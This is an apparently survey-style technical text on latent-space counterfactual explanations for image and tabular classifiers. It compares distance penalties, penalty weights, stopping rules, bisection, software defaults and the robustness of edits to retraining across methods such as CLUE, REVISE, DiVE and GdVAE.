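Pixel distances can be large even when people barely notice the change. Ley and colleagues shifted an MNIST digit sideways, vertically and diagonally, and measured the distance between each copy and the original. Both L1 and L2 distances were poor measures of similarity for shifts as small as five pixels, and measuring them between latent codes instead of images didn't solve the problem.

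An alternative is to pass both images through a network $R$, trained on some other task, and penalise $\|R(x) - R(x')\|_2^2$. If $R$ has learned to recognise objects wherever they appear, a small shift in an object's position should add little to the penalty. But the penalty also does not limit any other change that leaves $R$'s output the same.

If the features were the classifier's own output, the penalty would resist the change of class that the search is supposed to produce. CLUE has an optional penalty on changes in the prediction, and when Antorán and colleagues increased its weight, fewer edits changed the predicted class. This suits CLUE because it is meant only to reduce uncertainty.

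### Close to the original or close to average

Some methods add a penalty on $\|z\|_2^2$, the squared distance from the code to the origin. Under the VAE's prior, the negative log-probability of a code is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|_2^2$ plus a constant, so the penalty favours codes that are more likely under that prior. It does not depend on the input. For example, the code of a 4 with an extreme slant may lie far from the origin, and the penalty will then push the search towards straightening the digit even if the slant has no effect on the class.

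*GenFacts*, the time-series method that starts from an average of target-class codes, penalizes both the squared distance from the input, with a weight of 0.5, and the squared distance from the origin, with a weight of 0.001. Without the input penalty, the average distance from the input roughly doubled, from 97.5 to 194.2. Removing the origin penalty reduced the share of plausible results from 87.5% to 68.8%, according to an automatic test that compared them with the training data.

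*The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (2024) makes a similar distinction with a classifier built into the latent space. Its "local" edits take the shortest path across the decision boundary, while its "global" edits move towards a prototype of the other class. Global edits of different inputs therefore gradually become more alike. A global edit of the 4 would look more like a typical 9 and less like this writer's handwriting.

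### Searches without a penalty

A search without a penalty or a limit, such as Latent-CF, relies on its starting point and an early stop to keep the image close to the original. The classification loss $-\log p$ keeps falling as the target probability approaches 1, so a search that minimizes it keeps going after it crosses the boundary. On the parabola, if the search with a step size of 0.1 runs for ten steps instead of five, the target probability reaches 0.93 and the image is 2.91 from the input, about twice as far as the boundary point. Latent-CF partly avoids this because its loss rises again when the probability passes the chosen value.

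Even with a distance penalty, the starting point of the search can affect the size of the edit. Antorán and colleagues compared starting CLUE from the input's latent code with starting from the origin of the latent space. On MNIST, starting from the input's code gave smaller edits for a similar reduction in uncertainty, but on three of the four tabular datasets it made no visible difference. They suggest that the input's code lies near a local minimum of the distance term, and that the uncertainty term is often too weak to move the search far from it.

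### How reconstruction error distorts the distance

The search can compare the decoded image with the original, $d(x, D(z))$, or with the VAE's reconstruction of it, $d(D(z_0), D(z))$. *xGEMs*, REVISE, CLUE and *GenFacts* all use the original. The difference between the original and the edited image has two parts:

$$x - D(z) = \underbrace{x - D(z_0)}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{D(z_0) - D(z)}_{\text{change made by the search}}$$

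Suppose the VAE's blur changes 200 pixels by 0.1 each, and the search then closes the top of the 4 by turning ten other pixels from black to white. Blur accounts for 20 of the total L1 distance of 30 from the original, but only 2 of the total squared L2 distance of 12. An L1 penalty, the usual choice for keeping edits sparse, is therefore more sensitive to a blurry decoder than a squared L2 penalty is.

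Comparing the edited image with the original can also introduce changes unrelated to the class. If the encoder's code doesn't give the best possible reconstruction, the search can reduce the penalty by sharpening the image.

Comparing the result with the reconstruction gives a distance of 10 under both measures, because this comparison counts only what the search changed. If the VAE has erased a small mark from the original, the penalty doesn't include that change, although anyone who compares the original with the result can see it. Showing the reconstruction between the two images makes it clear that the VAE removed the mark, not the search.

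Antorán and colleagues measured the effect by varying the capacity of CLUE's VAE. With a small VAE, encoding and decoding an uncertain digit made the classifier much more certain before any search. The resulting edits mostly highlighted details that the VAE could not reproduce. Larger VAEs preserved more of the original uncertainty and gave smaller edits, and the classifier was about as certain about the final images as with a small VAE. To display an edit, they square each pixel difference and keep its sign. Squaring shrinks a difference of 0.1 to 0.01 and leaves a difference of 1 unchanged, so it hides most of the blur, along with any faint changes the search made.

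### Choosing the penalty weight

The parabola shows what $\lambda$ does. Take the same input, $(0, 0)$, and add the squared image distance to the loss:

$$L(z) = -\log p + \lambda\,(z^2 + z^4)$$

The search settles where the pull towards the target class equals the pull back towards the input:

$$(1-p)(2 + 2z) = \lambda\,(2z + 4z^3)$$

At the boundary, $z = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, so the left side is 2 and the right side is $6\lambda$. The search therefore settles on the boundary when $\lambda = 1/3$. Solving the same equation gives the other rows.

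| Penalty weight λ | Final code | Final image | Target probability | Distance from input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | (0.67, 0.45) | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | (1.00, 1.00) | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 | (1.27, 1.62) | 0.76 | 2.06 |
| 0.031 | 1.49 | (1.49, 2.22) | 0.90 | 2.67 |
| 0.01 | 1.67 | (1.67, 2.80) | 0.96 | 3.26 |
| 0.0018 | 1.93 | (1.93, 3.73) | 0.99 | 4.20 |

If $\lambda$ is too large, the search settles before the class changes. Even at $\lambda = 1/3$, a search with a step size of 0.1 reaches 0.99 after seven steps, then keeps getting closer to the boundary at 1 without crossing it. An L1 penalty can prevent the search from moving at all. At the input, the penalty rises at a rate of $\lambda$ while the classification loss falls at a rate of 1.9, so any $\lambda$ above 1.9 holds the code at 0. A squared penalty has zero slope at the input, so it always allows the first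 step.

If $\lambda$ is too small, the edit becomes larger than necessary. $\lambda$ also limits how confident the classifier can become, because the factor $1-p$ weakens the pull towards the target as $p$ rises. Reaching $p = 0.9$ requires $\lambda$ below about 0.031, and reaching $p = 0.99$ requires $\lambda$ below about 0.0018, which is about 17 times smaller.

No equation gives the right $\lambda$ for real data, so Antorán and colleagues chose it for each dataset by cross-validation, aiming for a penalty about as large as the uncertainty term. They report $\lambda$ multiplied by the number of inputs, which makes datasets of different sizes easier to compare. This product is between 1.5 and 3 for the tabular datasets and 25 for MNIST, where $\lambda$ itself is about 0.03. They gave MNIST a larger value because so many of its pixels are always black. When they varied $\lambda$ over a wide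 range, both the distance from the original and the reduction in uncertainty levelled off at the extremes.

A single $\lambda$ per dataset may still suit some images badly. Seldon, a software company, says in the documentation for its counterfactual search on raw inputs that the best $\lambda$ varies with the input and the target class, so its program searches for $\lambda$ too. The program first tries values from $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-10}$ to find a range in which counterfactuals exist. It then repeatedly halves that range to find the largest $\lambda$ that still brings the target class's probability within a set tolerance of the desired value, 0.05 by default. The default settings allow ten adjustments of $\lambda$, with up to 1,000 gradient steps each. The same schedule would work in a latent space, but every step would also have to pass through the decoder.

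### DiVE

All these penalties are based on the assumption that a smaller edit is a better explanation. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) questioned this in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*. If a classifier detects smiles, the easiest way to change its decision is usually to add or remove a smile. They call such an edit trivial because a developer learns little from it about what is wrong with the classifier. An edit that changes the decision by altering the hair colour would reveal a flaw.

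Their method, DiVE, looks for $n$ edits of the same image at once. It encodes the image as a code $z$ of 128 numbers, adds a different change $\varepsilon_i$ for each edit, and decodes $\tilde{x}_i = D(z + \varepsilon_i)$. The objective is

$$\sum_i \ell(f(\tilde{x}_i), t) + \lambda \sum_i \left(\|x - \tilde{x}_i\|_1 + \gamma\|\varepsilon_i\|_1\right) + \alpha \sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j}\left(\frac{\varepsilon_i^\top \varepsilon_j}{\|\varepsilon_i\|_2\|\varepsilon_j\|_2}\right)^2}$$

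The middle term, the proximity loss, penalises changes to both the image and the code. The last term is the diversity loss. The fraction inside it is the cosine of the angle between two code changes, so the loss is zero when all the changes are at right angles to each other and grows as they line up.

Rodríguez and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.001, which are comparable to CLUE's 0.03 once image size is taken into account. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values, and multiplying the weights by that number gives a range of 5 to 49, which includes CLUE's 25 for MNIST.

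DiVE replaces the ordinary VAE with a β-TCVAE, whose training discourages statistical dependence between the numbers in the code. This is meant to disentangle the code so that each number controls one feature and the L1 penalty on $\varepsilon_i$ limits how many features change. The training also compares images by their activations in a pretrained network instead of by pixels, which reduces blur.

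None of this prevents DiVE from adding a smile. To discourage trivial edits, Rodríguez and colleagues estimate how strongly each code number affects the classifier, using the Fisher information matrix:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_z \ln p(y|z)\; \nabla_z \ln p(y|z)^\top\right]$$

Here $p(y|z)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to label $y$ for the image decoded from $z$, and the average runs over images, codes and labels. Each diagonal entry of $F$ is the average squared effect of one code number on the log-probability. The code numbers with the largest entries probably control the attribute the classifier was built to detect.

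One variant, DiVE-Fisher, sorts the code numbers by these entries and divides them into groups. Masks, which are lists of zeros and ones that multiply $\varepsilon_i$, control which groups each edit can change. Another variant, DiVE-FisherSpectral, also uses the off-diagonal entries, which indicate which code numbers act together. It clusters those numbers and lets each edit change only one cluster. Edits to different clusters are at right angles, so this variant needs no diversity loss.

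### Is the smallest edit the most informative?

Rodríguez and colleagues tested DiVE on CelebA, more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, and used the method to look for gender bias in smile classifiers. They compared DiVE with *xGEMs* and with Progressive Exaggeration, which uses a generative adversarial network trained to change one classifier's output. xGEM+ is *xGEMs* with DiVE's network architecture, and xGEM++ adds the β-TCVAE to that.

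The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images in the feature space of an image-recognition network. A lower FID is better. The last two columns are for a classifier of the attribute "Young".

| Method | FID, "Smiling" | FID, "Young" | Attributes changed per edit | Non-trivial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xGEM | 106.3 | 117.9 | – | – |
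| xGEM+ | 66.9 | 59.5 | 6.92 | 18.6% |
| xGEM++ | – | – | 6.70 | 34.6% |
| Progressive Exaggeration | 35.8 | 53.4 | 3.74 | 5.1% |
| DiVE, VAE trained on pixel error | 55.9 | 47.7 | – | – |
| DiVE | 29.4 | 33.8 | 4.81 | 43.5% |
| DiVE-Fisher | – | – | 4.82 | 43.0% |
| DiVE-FisherSpectral | – | – | 4.58 | 51.1% |

Rodríguez and colleagues present FID as a measure of proximity, but it compares whole sets of images, so a method could score well by returning realistic photographs of the wrong people. Their face-verification test measures closeness more directly by checking whether a face-recognition network matches each edited face to its original. For "Smiling", the network matched 97.3% of the edits from DiVE, 91.2% from xGEM+ and none from the original *xGEMs* method.

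Progressive Exaggeration changed the fewest attributes, but only 5.1% of its edits were non-trivial. DiVE-FisherSpectral changed slightly more, and about half of its edits were non-trivial. xGEM+ changed the most attributes, but only 18.6% of its edits were non-trivial. Replacing xGEM+'s VAE with a β-TCVAE nearly doubled that share while hardly affecting the number of attributes changed, so what the search can change seems to matter more than how many attributes it changes. Sorting the numbers in the latent code by influence made no difference to the share of non-trivial edits, but clustering them raised it by almost eight percentage points.

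These percentages depend on how the test defines "non-trivial". An edit counts if it changes the classifier's answer and the new answer differs from that of a second network trained on far more faces. When 20 people judged the edits instead, the share of non-trivial edits was 38.4% for xGEM+ and 41.9% for DiVE-FisherSpectral, a gap of 3.5 points, compared with more than 30 when the second network was used. The people's answers correlated only weakly with the second network's, so most of DiVE's apparent advantage may come from using that network to judge the edits.

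A non-trivial edit is also useful mainly for finding flaws in the classifier. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier uses the mouth learns more from an edit that changes only the smile.

*GenFacts* provides further evidence against ranking explanations by edit size alone. Five people judged whether edited radar recordings of ambiguous hand gestures clearly showed how to correct the movement. They accepted 90.4% of the edits from *GenFacts*, 2.1% of those from the method with by far the smallest edits, and only 9.7% of those from the method with the largest. The methods differ in much more than edit size, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

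A more direct test is whether an edit helps people predict what the model will do. Antorán and colleagues showed machine-learning students a record the model was uncertain about and a similar one it was certain about, then asked whether the model would be certain about a third. The students answered 82% correctly when CLUE had generated the second record, compared with 62% when it was a random real one. The study used tabular data and didn't compare different values of $\lambda$, so it doesn't show whether smaller edits would have helped more.

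## Which rules end the search?

The objective sets the direction the code moves, and the stopping rule determines which image along the path becomes the counterfactual. Most searches use one or more of the six conditions below, where `label` is the class with the highest probability, `p` is the target probability, `L` is the loss and `k` is the number of steps taken.

```
label change           label(x') == t
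confidence threshold   p >= threshold
chosen probability     loss(p, p_chosen) <= tol
plateau                L_previous - L < 0.01 * L_start, three steps running
step limit             k >= k_max
fixed budget           k >= k_max, then return the closest valid x' seen
```

### When the label changes

REVISE, by Joshi and colleagues, uses the label-change rule. With more than two classes, the rule has to specify the target class. In the MNIST run from *xGEMs* where the label changed from 5 to 8 and then to 7, a rule that accepted any new label would have stopped the search at 8. The search described in Seldon's *CF* accepts any other class by default, which is enough to show what would stop the digit from being classified as a 5, but not what would make it a 7.

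Under this rule, the similarity penalty affects the search path but doesn't determine where it ends. On the parabola with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.1, the label changes after five steps, at a target probability of 0.57 and a distance of 1.56 from the input. The minimum of the objective is at a probability of 0.76 and a distance of 2.06.

*xGEMs* is ambiguous about when the search stops. Joshi and colleagues define the counterfactual as the minimum of their objective, and their pseudocode loops "while Not converged". But in the text they describe a search that stops when the label switches and returns the image at that point. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two readings give the two images above. With $\lambda = 1$, the label never switches, and a search that runs to convergence returns an image of the original class.

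### When the probability is close to a chosen value

Latent-CF stops when the loss between the probability of the target class and a chosen value falls within a tolerance. Balasubramanian and colleagues choose 0.5 to reach the decision boundary, but a search that approaches 0.5 from below enters the accepted range before it crosses the boundary. On the parabola, with cross-entropy against 0.5 as the loss, a step size of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05 in the probability, the search stops after 12 steps at 0.46, and the classifier still assigns the image to the original class. A smaller tolerance brings the image closer to the boundary without taking it across. Choosing a value of at least 0.5 plus the tolerance prevents the search from stopping short of the boundary.

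The tolerance also has to suit the loss. Squared error can fall to zero, but cross-entropy against a target of 0.5 never falls below 0.69, so a search that stops only when the loss reaches 0.01 never ends.

The pseudocode for Latent-CF has no step limit, and large steps can keep it running forever. On the parabola with a step size of 0.6, the search jumps back and forth across the boundary, and the target probability alternates between about 0.22 and 0.71. Any implementation therefore needs a step limit in addition to its main stopping rule.

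### When the loss stops falling

CLUE lowers the classifier's uncertainty and has no target class, so its search can't stop on reaching a chosen label or probability. Antorán and colleagues instead base the stopping rule on the whole loss, which is the entropy $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ plus the weighted L1 distance from the input. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when each has probability 0.5, and 0.20 when the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. The classifier is a Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of many plausible sets of weights, so disagreement among those predictions can also raise the entropy.

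The search uses Adam with a step size of 0.1 and runs for 3 to 35 steps. Within that range, it stops once three consecutive steps each reduce the loss by less than 1% of its starting value. Adam changes each number in the code by at most about 0.1 per step, so the 35-step limit also keeps each number within about 3.5 of its starting value.

The starting loss includes the VAE's reconstruction error. If that error makes up half of the starting loss, the 1% threshold is twice what it would be with a perfect reconstruction. A blurrier VAE can therefore end the search earlier, even with the same classifier.

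A plateau rule is riskier when the goal is to change the class, because the loss can stop falling before the class changes. With $\lambda = 1$ on the parabola, CLUE's rule ends the search after seven steps, at a target probability of 0.23. The rule can also fail without any penalty. If the search minimises $1 - p$ instead of $-\log p$, again with plain gradient steps of size 0.1, the initial slope is so gentle that each of the first three steps lowers the loss by only about 0.001. This is below the threshold of 0.0095, so the search stops at once, with a target probability of 0.05.

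One solution is to require both a plateau and a valid result, as does DiCE, a library that searches for several counterfactuals at once for a row of tabular data. In the source code published by InterpretML, the default search runs for at least 500 steps. It then stops when the loss has changed by no more than 0.00001 since the previous step and every candidate is on the correct side of the probability threshold, or when it reaches 5,000 steps.

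DiCE also rounds each candidate to legal values before it checks the class. Image searches need the same precaution, because saving an image with 256 brightness levels shifts each pixel by up to 0.002 on a 0-to-1 scale. That may be enough to undo a label change if the image is very close to the decision boundary.

### What each rule returns

The table shows each rule applied to the parabola. Every search starts from the image $(0, 0)$ and uses a step size of 0.1 and no penalty. The chosen-probability search uses cross-entropy against 0.5, and all the others use $-\log p$.

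| Rule | Steps | Target probability | Distance from input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen probability, 0.5 ± 0.05 | 12 | 0.46 | 1.34 |
| Label change | 5 | 0.64 | 1.73 |
| Confidence threshold, 0.9 | 9 | 0.91 | 2.77 |
| Plateau, 1% for three steps | 11 | 0.94 | 3.02 |
| Step limit, 35 | 35 | 0.99 | 4.15 |
| Fixed budget of 35, closest valid image | 35 | 0.64 | 1.73 |

The largest edit in the table is about three times the size of the smallest, even though every row uses the same input, decoder and classifier. When one paper reports smaller edits than another, its search may simply have stopped sooner.

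This search moves further from the input at every step, so the fixed budget returns the same image as the label-change rule but uses seven times as much computation. Keeping the best image helps when a search crosses the boundary and comes back, or when it runs several times with different settings.

Seldon's program tries a series of penalty weights and returns the valid input closest to the original, listing the other valid ones separately. To save time, it moves on to another weight after 50 consecutive steps that all produce valid inputs or all produce invalid ones.

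DiCE also stores a backup in case its final candidates are invalid. The backup is the valid set whose probabilities are closest to the threshold, which may not be the set closest to the input. For example, the parabola's two boundary points, $(1, 1)$ and $(-3, 9)$, both have a target probability of exactly 0.5, so comparing their probabilities doesn't show which is closer to the input.

### Overshoot

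A label-change rule returns the first valid image the search reaches, which may be far past the boundary. On the parabola with a step size of 0.5 and no penalty, the search takes two steps:

| Step | Code | Target probability | Distance from input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 0.994 | 4.55 |

The boundary point is at a distance of 1.41, so the returned edit is more than three times as large as necessary. The classifier was about to switch class after the first step, but someone who sees only the final image and its probability of 0.994 might conclude that switching takes a large change.

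Smaller steps reduce the overshoot but make the search longer. With a step size of 0.01, the code moves by about 0.02 per step near the boundary, so the search ends at a code between 1 and 1.02 after more than 40 steps.

Bisection takes less computation. When the label changes, the last two codes lie on opposite sides of the boundary. The program decodes the midpoint between them and classifies the resulting image. The midpoint replaces the valid code if the image is valid and the invalid code otherwise, so each round halves the gap between the two codes.

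```
a ← last code before the label changed
b ← first code after it changed
repeat n times:
    m ← (a + b) / 2
    if label(D(m)) == t:  b ← m
    else:                 a ← m
return D(b)
```

Bisection between codes 0.95 and 2.02 gives the midpoints 1.49, 1.22, 1.09 and 1.02, all of which are valid. Over these four rounds, the target probability falls from 0.994 to 0.52 and the distance from 4.55 to 1.46. Bisection needs no gradients, so each round takes less computation than a step of the search. It also works for a confidence threshold if the test is changed to $p \geq$ threshold.

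Bisection always keeps one valid and one invalid code, so it closes in on a boundary between them, though this may not be the boundary nearest the input. If the target probability rises and falls several times between the two codes, as in the MNIST test by Theobald and colleagues, bisection may skip an earlier crossing. If the last step was long, checking a few evenly spaced codes along it before bisecting reduces this risk.

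### Searches that fail

A search that reaches its step limit still returns an image, and the image doesn't show that the search failed. A method's validity, the share of its searches that end in the target class, should therefore be calculated over every search attempted, including those that ran out of steps.

Leaving out the failures makes a method look better than it is, because the inputs furthest from the boundary tend to fail first. The parabola shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the codes at steps 0 to 4 of the search with step size 0.1 (0, 0.19, 0.41, 0.66 and 0.92) are five separate inputs. Under the label-change rule, they need five, four, three, two and one steps respectively, and all end at the same image, $(1.14, 1.30)$.

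| Step limit | Valid | Average distance, valid searches only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 0.95 |

Lowering the limit from five to three cuts the average distance by 23% because the two largest edits drop out of the average, not because any edit becomes smaller. A fair comparison of two methods gives the validity of each over all inputs, but compares distances only on the inputs where both succeeded.

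When a search fails, it also helps to record the target probability at the final step and the last few changes in the loss, which usually show why it failed. If the probability was still rising, a higher step limit may be enough. If the loss had settled, more steps won't help, and the search needs a smaller penalty weight or a different starting point.

Software can make a failed search easy or hard to notice. The result record in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.counterfactual* starts with no counterfactual and has a separate field for success. If DiCE has no valid backup, it still returns its final candidates with their predicted probabilities, so the user has to check which side of the threshold each candidate is on.

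### What the software does by default

CounterfactualExplanations.jl, a package for the Julia programming language, includes REVISE and CLUE among its methods. According to JuliaTrustworthyAI's *Reference* for the package, the search stops by default when the target probability exceeds a threshold, or after a maximum number of steps. The user can instead choose to run it for a fixed number of steps, or to stop when both the gradient and the changes to the input are small. The last option defaults to a threshold of 0.5, a gradient tolerance of 0.01 and a limit of 100 steps. If the user asks for several counterfactuals at once, this option requires only 75% of them to succeed.

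An earlier option from JuliaTrustworthyAI, called strict convergence, let the search continue past the threshold as long as the objective kept improving. Version 1.0.0 dates from April 2024 (JuliaTrustworthyAI, 2024). Defaults like these can change between releases, so anyone who reports results should give the version along with the rule.

The package applies the same default stopping rule to all its gradient-based methods, so a method's name doesn't identify its rule. In the 2019 paper, REVISE stops when the label changes, but in the MNIST example in JuliaTrustworthyAI's documentation, it runs until confidence reaches 0.95. On the parabola, the point where the search reaches 0.95 is more than twice as far from the input as the boundary point. A benchmark that lists only "REVISE" could have used either rule.

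The package also measures validity in two ways. Its ordinary measure uses a threshold of 0.5 by default, and its strict measure uses the probability the user requested. If the user requests 0.95 and the search runs out of steps at 0.6, the result is valid only by the ordinary measure.

Seldon's default is effectively a confidence threshold too. Its target probability is 1, with a tolerance of 0.05, so it accepts any probability of 0.95 or higher. DiCE's default threshold is 0.5, so users who switch between these programs without changing the settings will get edits of quite different sizes.

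With more than two classes, reaching a probability threshold is not the same as changing the label. A target class with a probability above 0.5 always ranks first, but it can also rank first with 0.3 if the rest is spread fairly evenly over nine other classes. One method in the Julia package, which samples points around the input instead of following a gradient, sets its default threshold at 1 divided by the number of classes. For ten digits the threshold is 0.1, which the target digit can reach while another digit still has a probability of almost 0.9.

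### A closed form instead of a loop

If the classifier is linear in the latent code, no search is needed, and therefore no stopping rule. Suppose it computes a score $s(z) = w^\top z + b$ and converts it to a target probability with the logistic function. To request a probability $p^*$, invert that function:

$$s^* = \log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

The task is then to find the shortest change $v$ to the code that gives $s(z + v) = s^*$, which means $w^\top v = s^* - s(z)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w^\top v| \leq \|w\|\,\|v\|$, with equality only when $v$ is parallel to $w$. Any valid change is therefore at least $|s^* - s(z)| / \|w\|$ long, and the shortest is a multiple of $w$. Substituting $v = \kappa w$ and solving for $\kappa$ gives

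$$z' = z + \frac{s^* - s(z)}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

We can check this with $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = -3$ from the parabola example, now treating the two inputs as a latent code. At $z = (0, 0)$, the score is −3. Requesting a probability of 0.5 gives $s^* = 0$ and a multiplier of 3/5, so the new code is $(1.2, 0.6)$, the boundary point nearest to $z$. Requesting 0.9 gives $s^* = 2.20$ and the code $(2.08, 1.04)$. In both cases, the new code has exactly the requested probability.

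The one-step edit from *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* applies the same principle along a chosen feature direction.

*The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* builds its classifier so that this formula applies. The model trains a VAE and a classifier together and learns a Gaussian distribution of codes for each class. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class for a given code. If the two classes share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the quadratic terms in the two log-densities cancel, which leaves a linear score with

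$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_t - \mu_o)$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\mu_o$ are the mean codes of the target class and the original class. GdVAE can also measure distance relative to the spread of each coordinate, which is called the Mahalanobis distance. The shortest edit then runs along $\Sigma w = \mu_t - \mu_o$, parallel to the line between the two means.

The formula guarantees the classifier's probability for the new code, but the user receives an image. GdVAE has to encode that image to classify it, and the resulting code may differ from the one it decoded. Training therefore moves a code by a random amount along the edit direction, decodes and re-encodes it, and applies a consistency loss that penalises the KL divergence between the encoder's new distribution and the intended one.

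The 2024 paper tested this by requesting every probability from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 for each image, then comparing each requested probability with the one predicted for the re-encoded image. The table shows the correlation between the two and the typical error (the square root of the published mean squared error). "Local" is the shortest edit by Mahalanobis distance, and "global" moves towards the target class's mean code. Progressive Exaggeration is the adversarial method from the DiVE comparison, adapted here to GdVAE's architecture.

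| Method | Correlation, MNIST | Typical error, MNIST | Correlation, CelebA | Typical error, CelebA | FID, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GdVAE, local | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 85.6 |
| GdVAE, global | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 128.9 |
| Progressive Exaggeration | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 191.7 |

On digits the check mostly succeeds. On faces, a typical error of 0.19 means a request for a probability of 0.6 could easily return an image that the classifier assigns to the original class. The methods that match the requested probability more closely on faces also have a worse FID, so their images are somewhat less realistic. A loop that decodes and classifies the image at every step avoids this mismatch between requested and actual probability, provided it tests the same image it returns.

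A short search could correct the remaining error by re-encoding the image, measuring its probability and adjusting the request. But the closed form works only because GdVAE trains its own classifier on the codes. For an existing classifier that takes pixels, the score is a nonlinear function of the code, so the search still needs a loop and a stopping rule.

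## How confident should the classifier be before the search stops?

A confidence threshold of 0.5 gives the smallest edit, and raising it moves the image further from the original. On the parabola, the target probability depends on a score, which is 0 at a probability of 0.5, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. The table shows where the search would stop if its steps were too small to overshoot the threshold noticeably.

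| Threshold | Code | Distance from input | Smallest pixel change that reverses the decision | Target probability if the score falls by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 1.49 | 2.67 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 1.93 | 4.20 | 2.05 | 0.98 |

At 0.5 the classifier favors neither class. For the open-topped 4, the image might now have a nearly closed top, which one person reads as a 4 and another as a 9. The slightest change back toward a 4 reverses the decision. The last column simulates retraining with a new classifier that scores every image 0.5 lower. This classifier rejects the edit that stopped at 0.5 and accepts the other two.

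Raising the threshold for extra safety adds more distance the higher the threshold already is. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 1.26, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 1.53.

### Do edits survive retraining?

Developers retrain classifiers when new data arrive, and the decision boundary moves each time. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the smallest counterfactuals often lie close to the boundary, which makes them particularly unstable. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured this instability on four tabular datasets in *Robust to Which Model Change?*. They trained five neural networks per dataset, generated edits for each network, and tested every edit on 200 altered versions of that network. The alterations included new random starting weights, resampled training data, a different architecture and small random changes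 to the weights.

Kostrzewa and Zięba compared the 2017 search by Wachter and colleagues with several methods designed to produce edits that survive changes to the classifier. One of these, RobX, adds small random noise to a candidate edit many times and records the target probability each time. Its stability score is the average of these probabilities minus their standard deviation. If the score is below a threshold, RobX moves the candidate towards a real training example of the target class whose own score meets the threshold. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the threshold at either the median or the 90th percentile of the scores of real target-class examples.

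| Dataset | Wachter: edits that survive | Wachter: distance | RobX, median: threshold | RobX, median: edits that survive | RobX, median: distance | RobX, 90th percentile: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 67.8% | 1.16 | 0.989–0.997 | 99.9% | 1.92 | 2.62 |
| Diabetes | 58.6% | 0.45 | 0.783–0.834 | 100.0% | 1.36 | 2.32 |
| Wine Quality | 60.2% | 0.31 | 0.799–0.813 | 99.9% | 0.80 | 1.30 |
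| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.741–0.746 | 100.0% | 0.96 | 1.37 |

On HELOC, an edit from the 2017 search had little better than an even chance of surviving a change to the network. Resampling the training data had the largest effect on the networks, yet it changed only 4.9% of predictions on ordinary test records. The edits fail much more often because they lie where the networks disagree.

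The stricter RobX threshold increased the distance by 36% to 71% but hardly raised the share of edits that survived, because nearly all of them already survived with the threshold at the median. RobX also moves edits towards real examples, so its success isn't due to the threshold alone.

Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, test the threshold more directly. Their method, CROCE, trains 40 versions of a classifier on resampled data and averages the probabilities they give the target class. It then looks for an edit in a region where realistic records have an average above a chosen minimum. They varied this minimum from 0.55 to 0.95 and tested whether the edits survived on 30 new classifiers trained on different data. Raising the minimum to 0.7 or 0.8 produced most of the gain in survival, and raising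 it further mainly moved the edits farther from the original records. The figures below are for neural networks.

| Minimum average probability | Diabetes: edits that survive | Diabetes: L1 distance | HELOC: edits that survive | HELOC: L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90.2% | 0.63 | 92.9% | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 96.0% | 0.78 | 96.6% | 2.56 |
| 0.9 | 99.4% | 0.99 | 97.7% | 3.25 |

An average of 0.8 over 40 classifiers is stronger evidence than a probability of 0.8 from one of them, so these values don't carry over directly to an ordinary search. Both studies also use tabular data, where edits have 2 to 30 inputs to change, so the same thresholds may not be right for images.

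### Distance is a poor guide to safety

A larger edit isn't necessarily more likely to keep its effect when the classifier is retrained. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) compared the size of each edit with the share of 100 retrained networks that reversed its effect. Size explained 6% or less of the variation in that share on five of six tabular datasets, and 17% on the sixth. They also proved that, even in a network with one hidden layer, moving an edit away from one piece of the decision boundary can bring it closer to another.

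Their theory suggests looking for confidence together with smoothness, meaning that the classifier's output changes slowly around the edit. They start from an existing counterfactual and search a ball around it for the point $x'$ that maximises

$$\int_0^1 f_t(u x')\, du$$

This is the average target probability along a straight line from an all-zero input to the edit. It is high when the probability is high at the edit and along much of the line, which rules out a narrow peak. On HELOC, networks trained with new random seeds reversed 61% of the minimum-distance edits but none of the edits from this second search. However, the average distance rose from 0.11 to 1.71. On a dataset of seizure recordings, the share of reversals fell from 77% to 13%, while the distance rose by only 17%.

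Black and colleagues also tested a method that samples codes from a VAE's latent space around the input's code. New random seeds reversed 1% to 35% of its edits, compared with 30% to 77% for the minimum-distance search, but its edits were 1.6 to 18 times as large. Searching a latent space therefore seems to make edits more stable, though some of that benefit may come from moving further into the target class.

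### How much change does a threshold tolerate?

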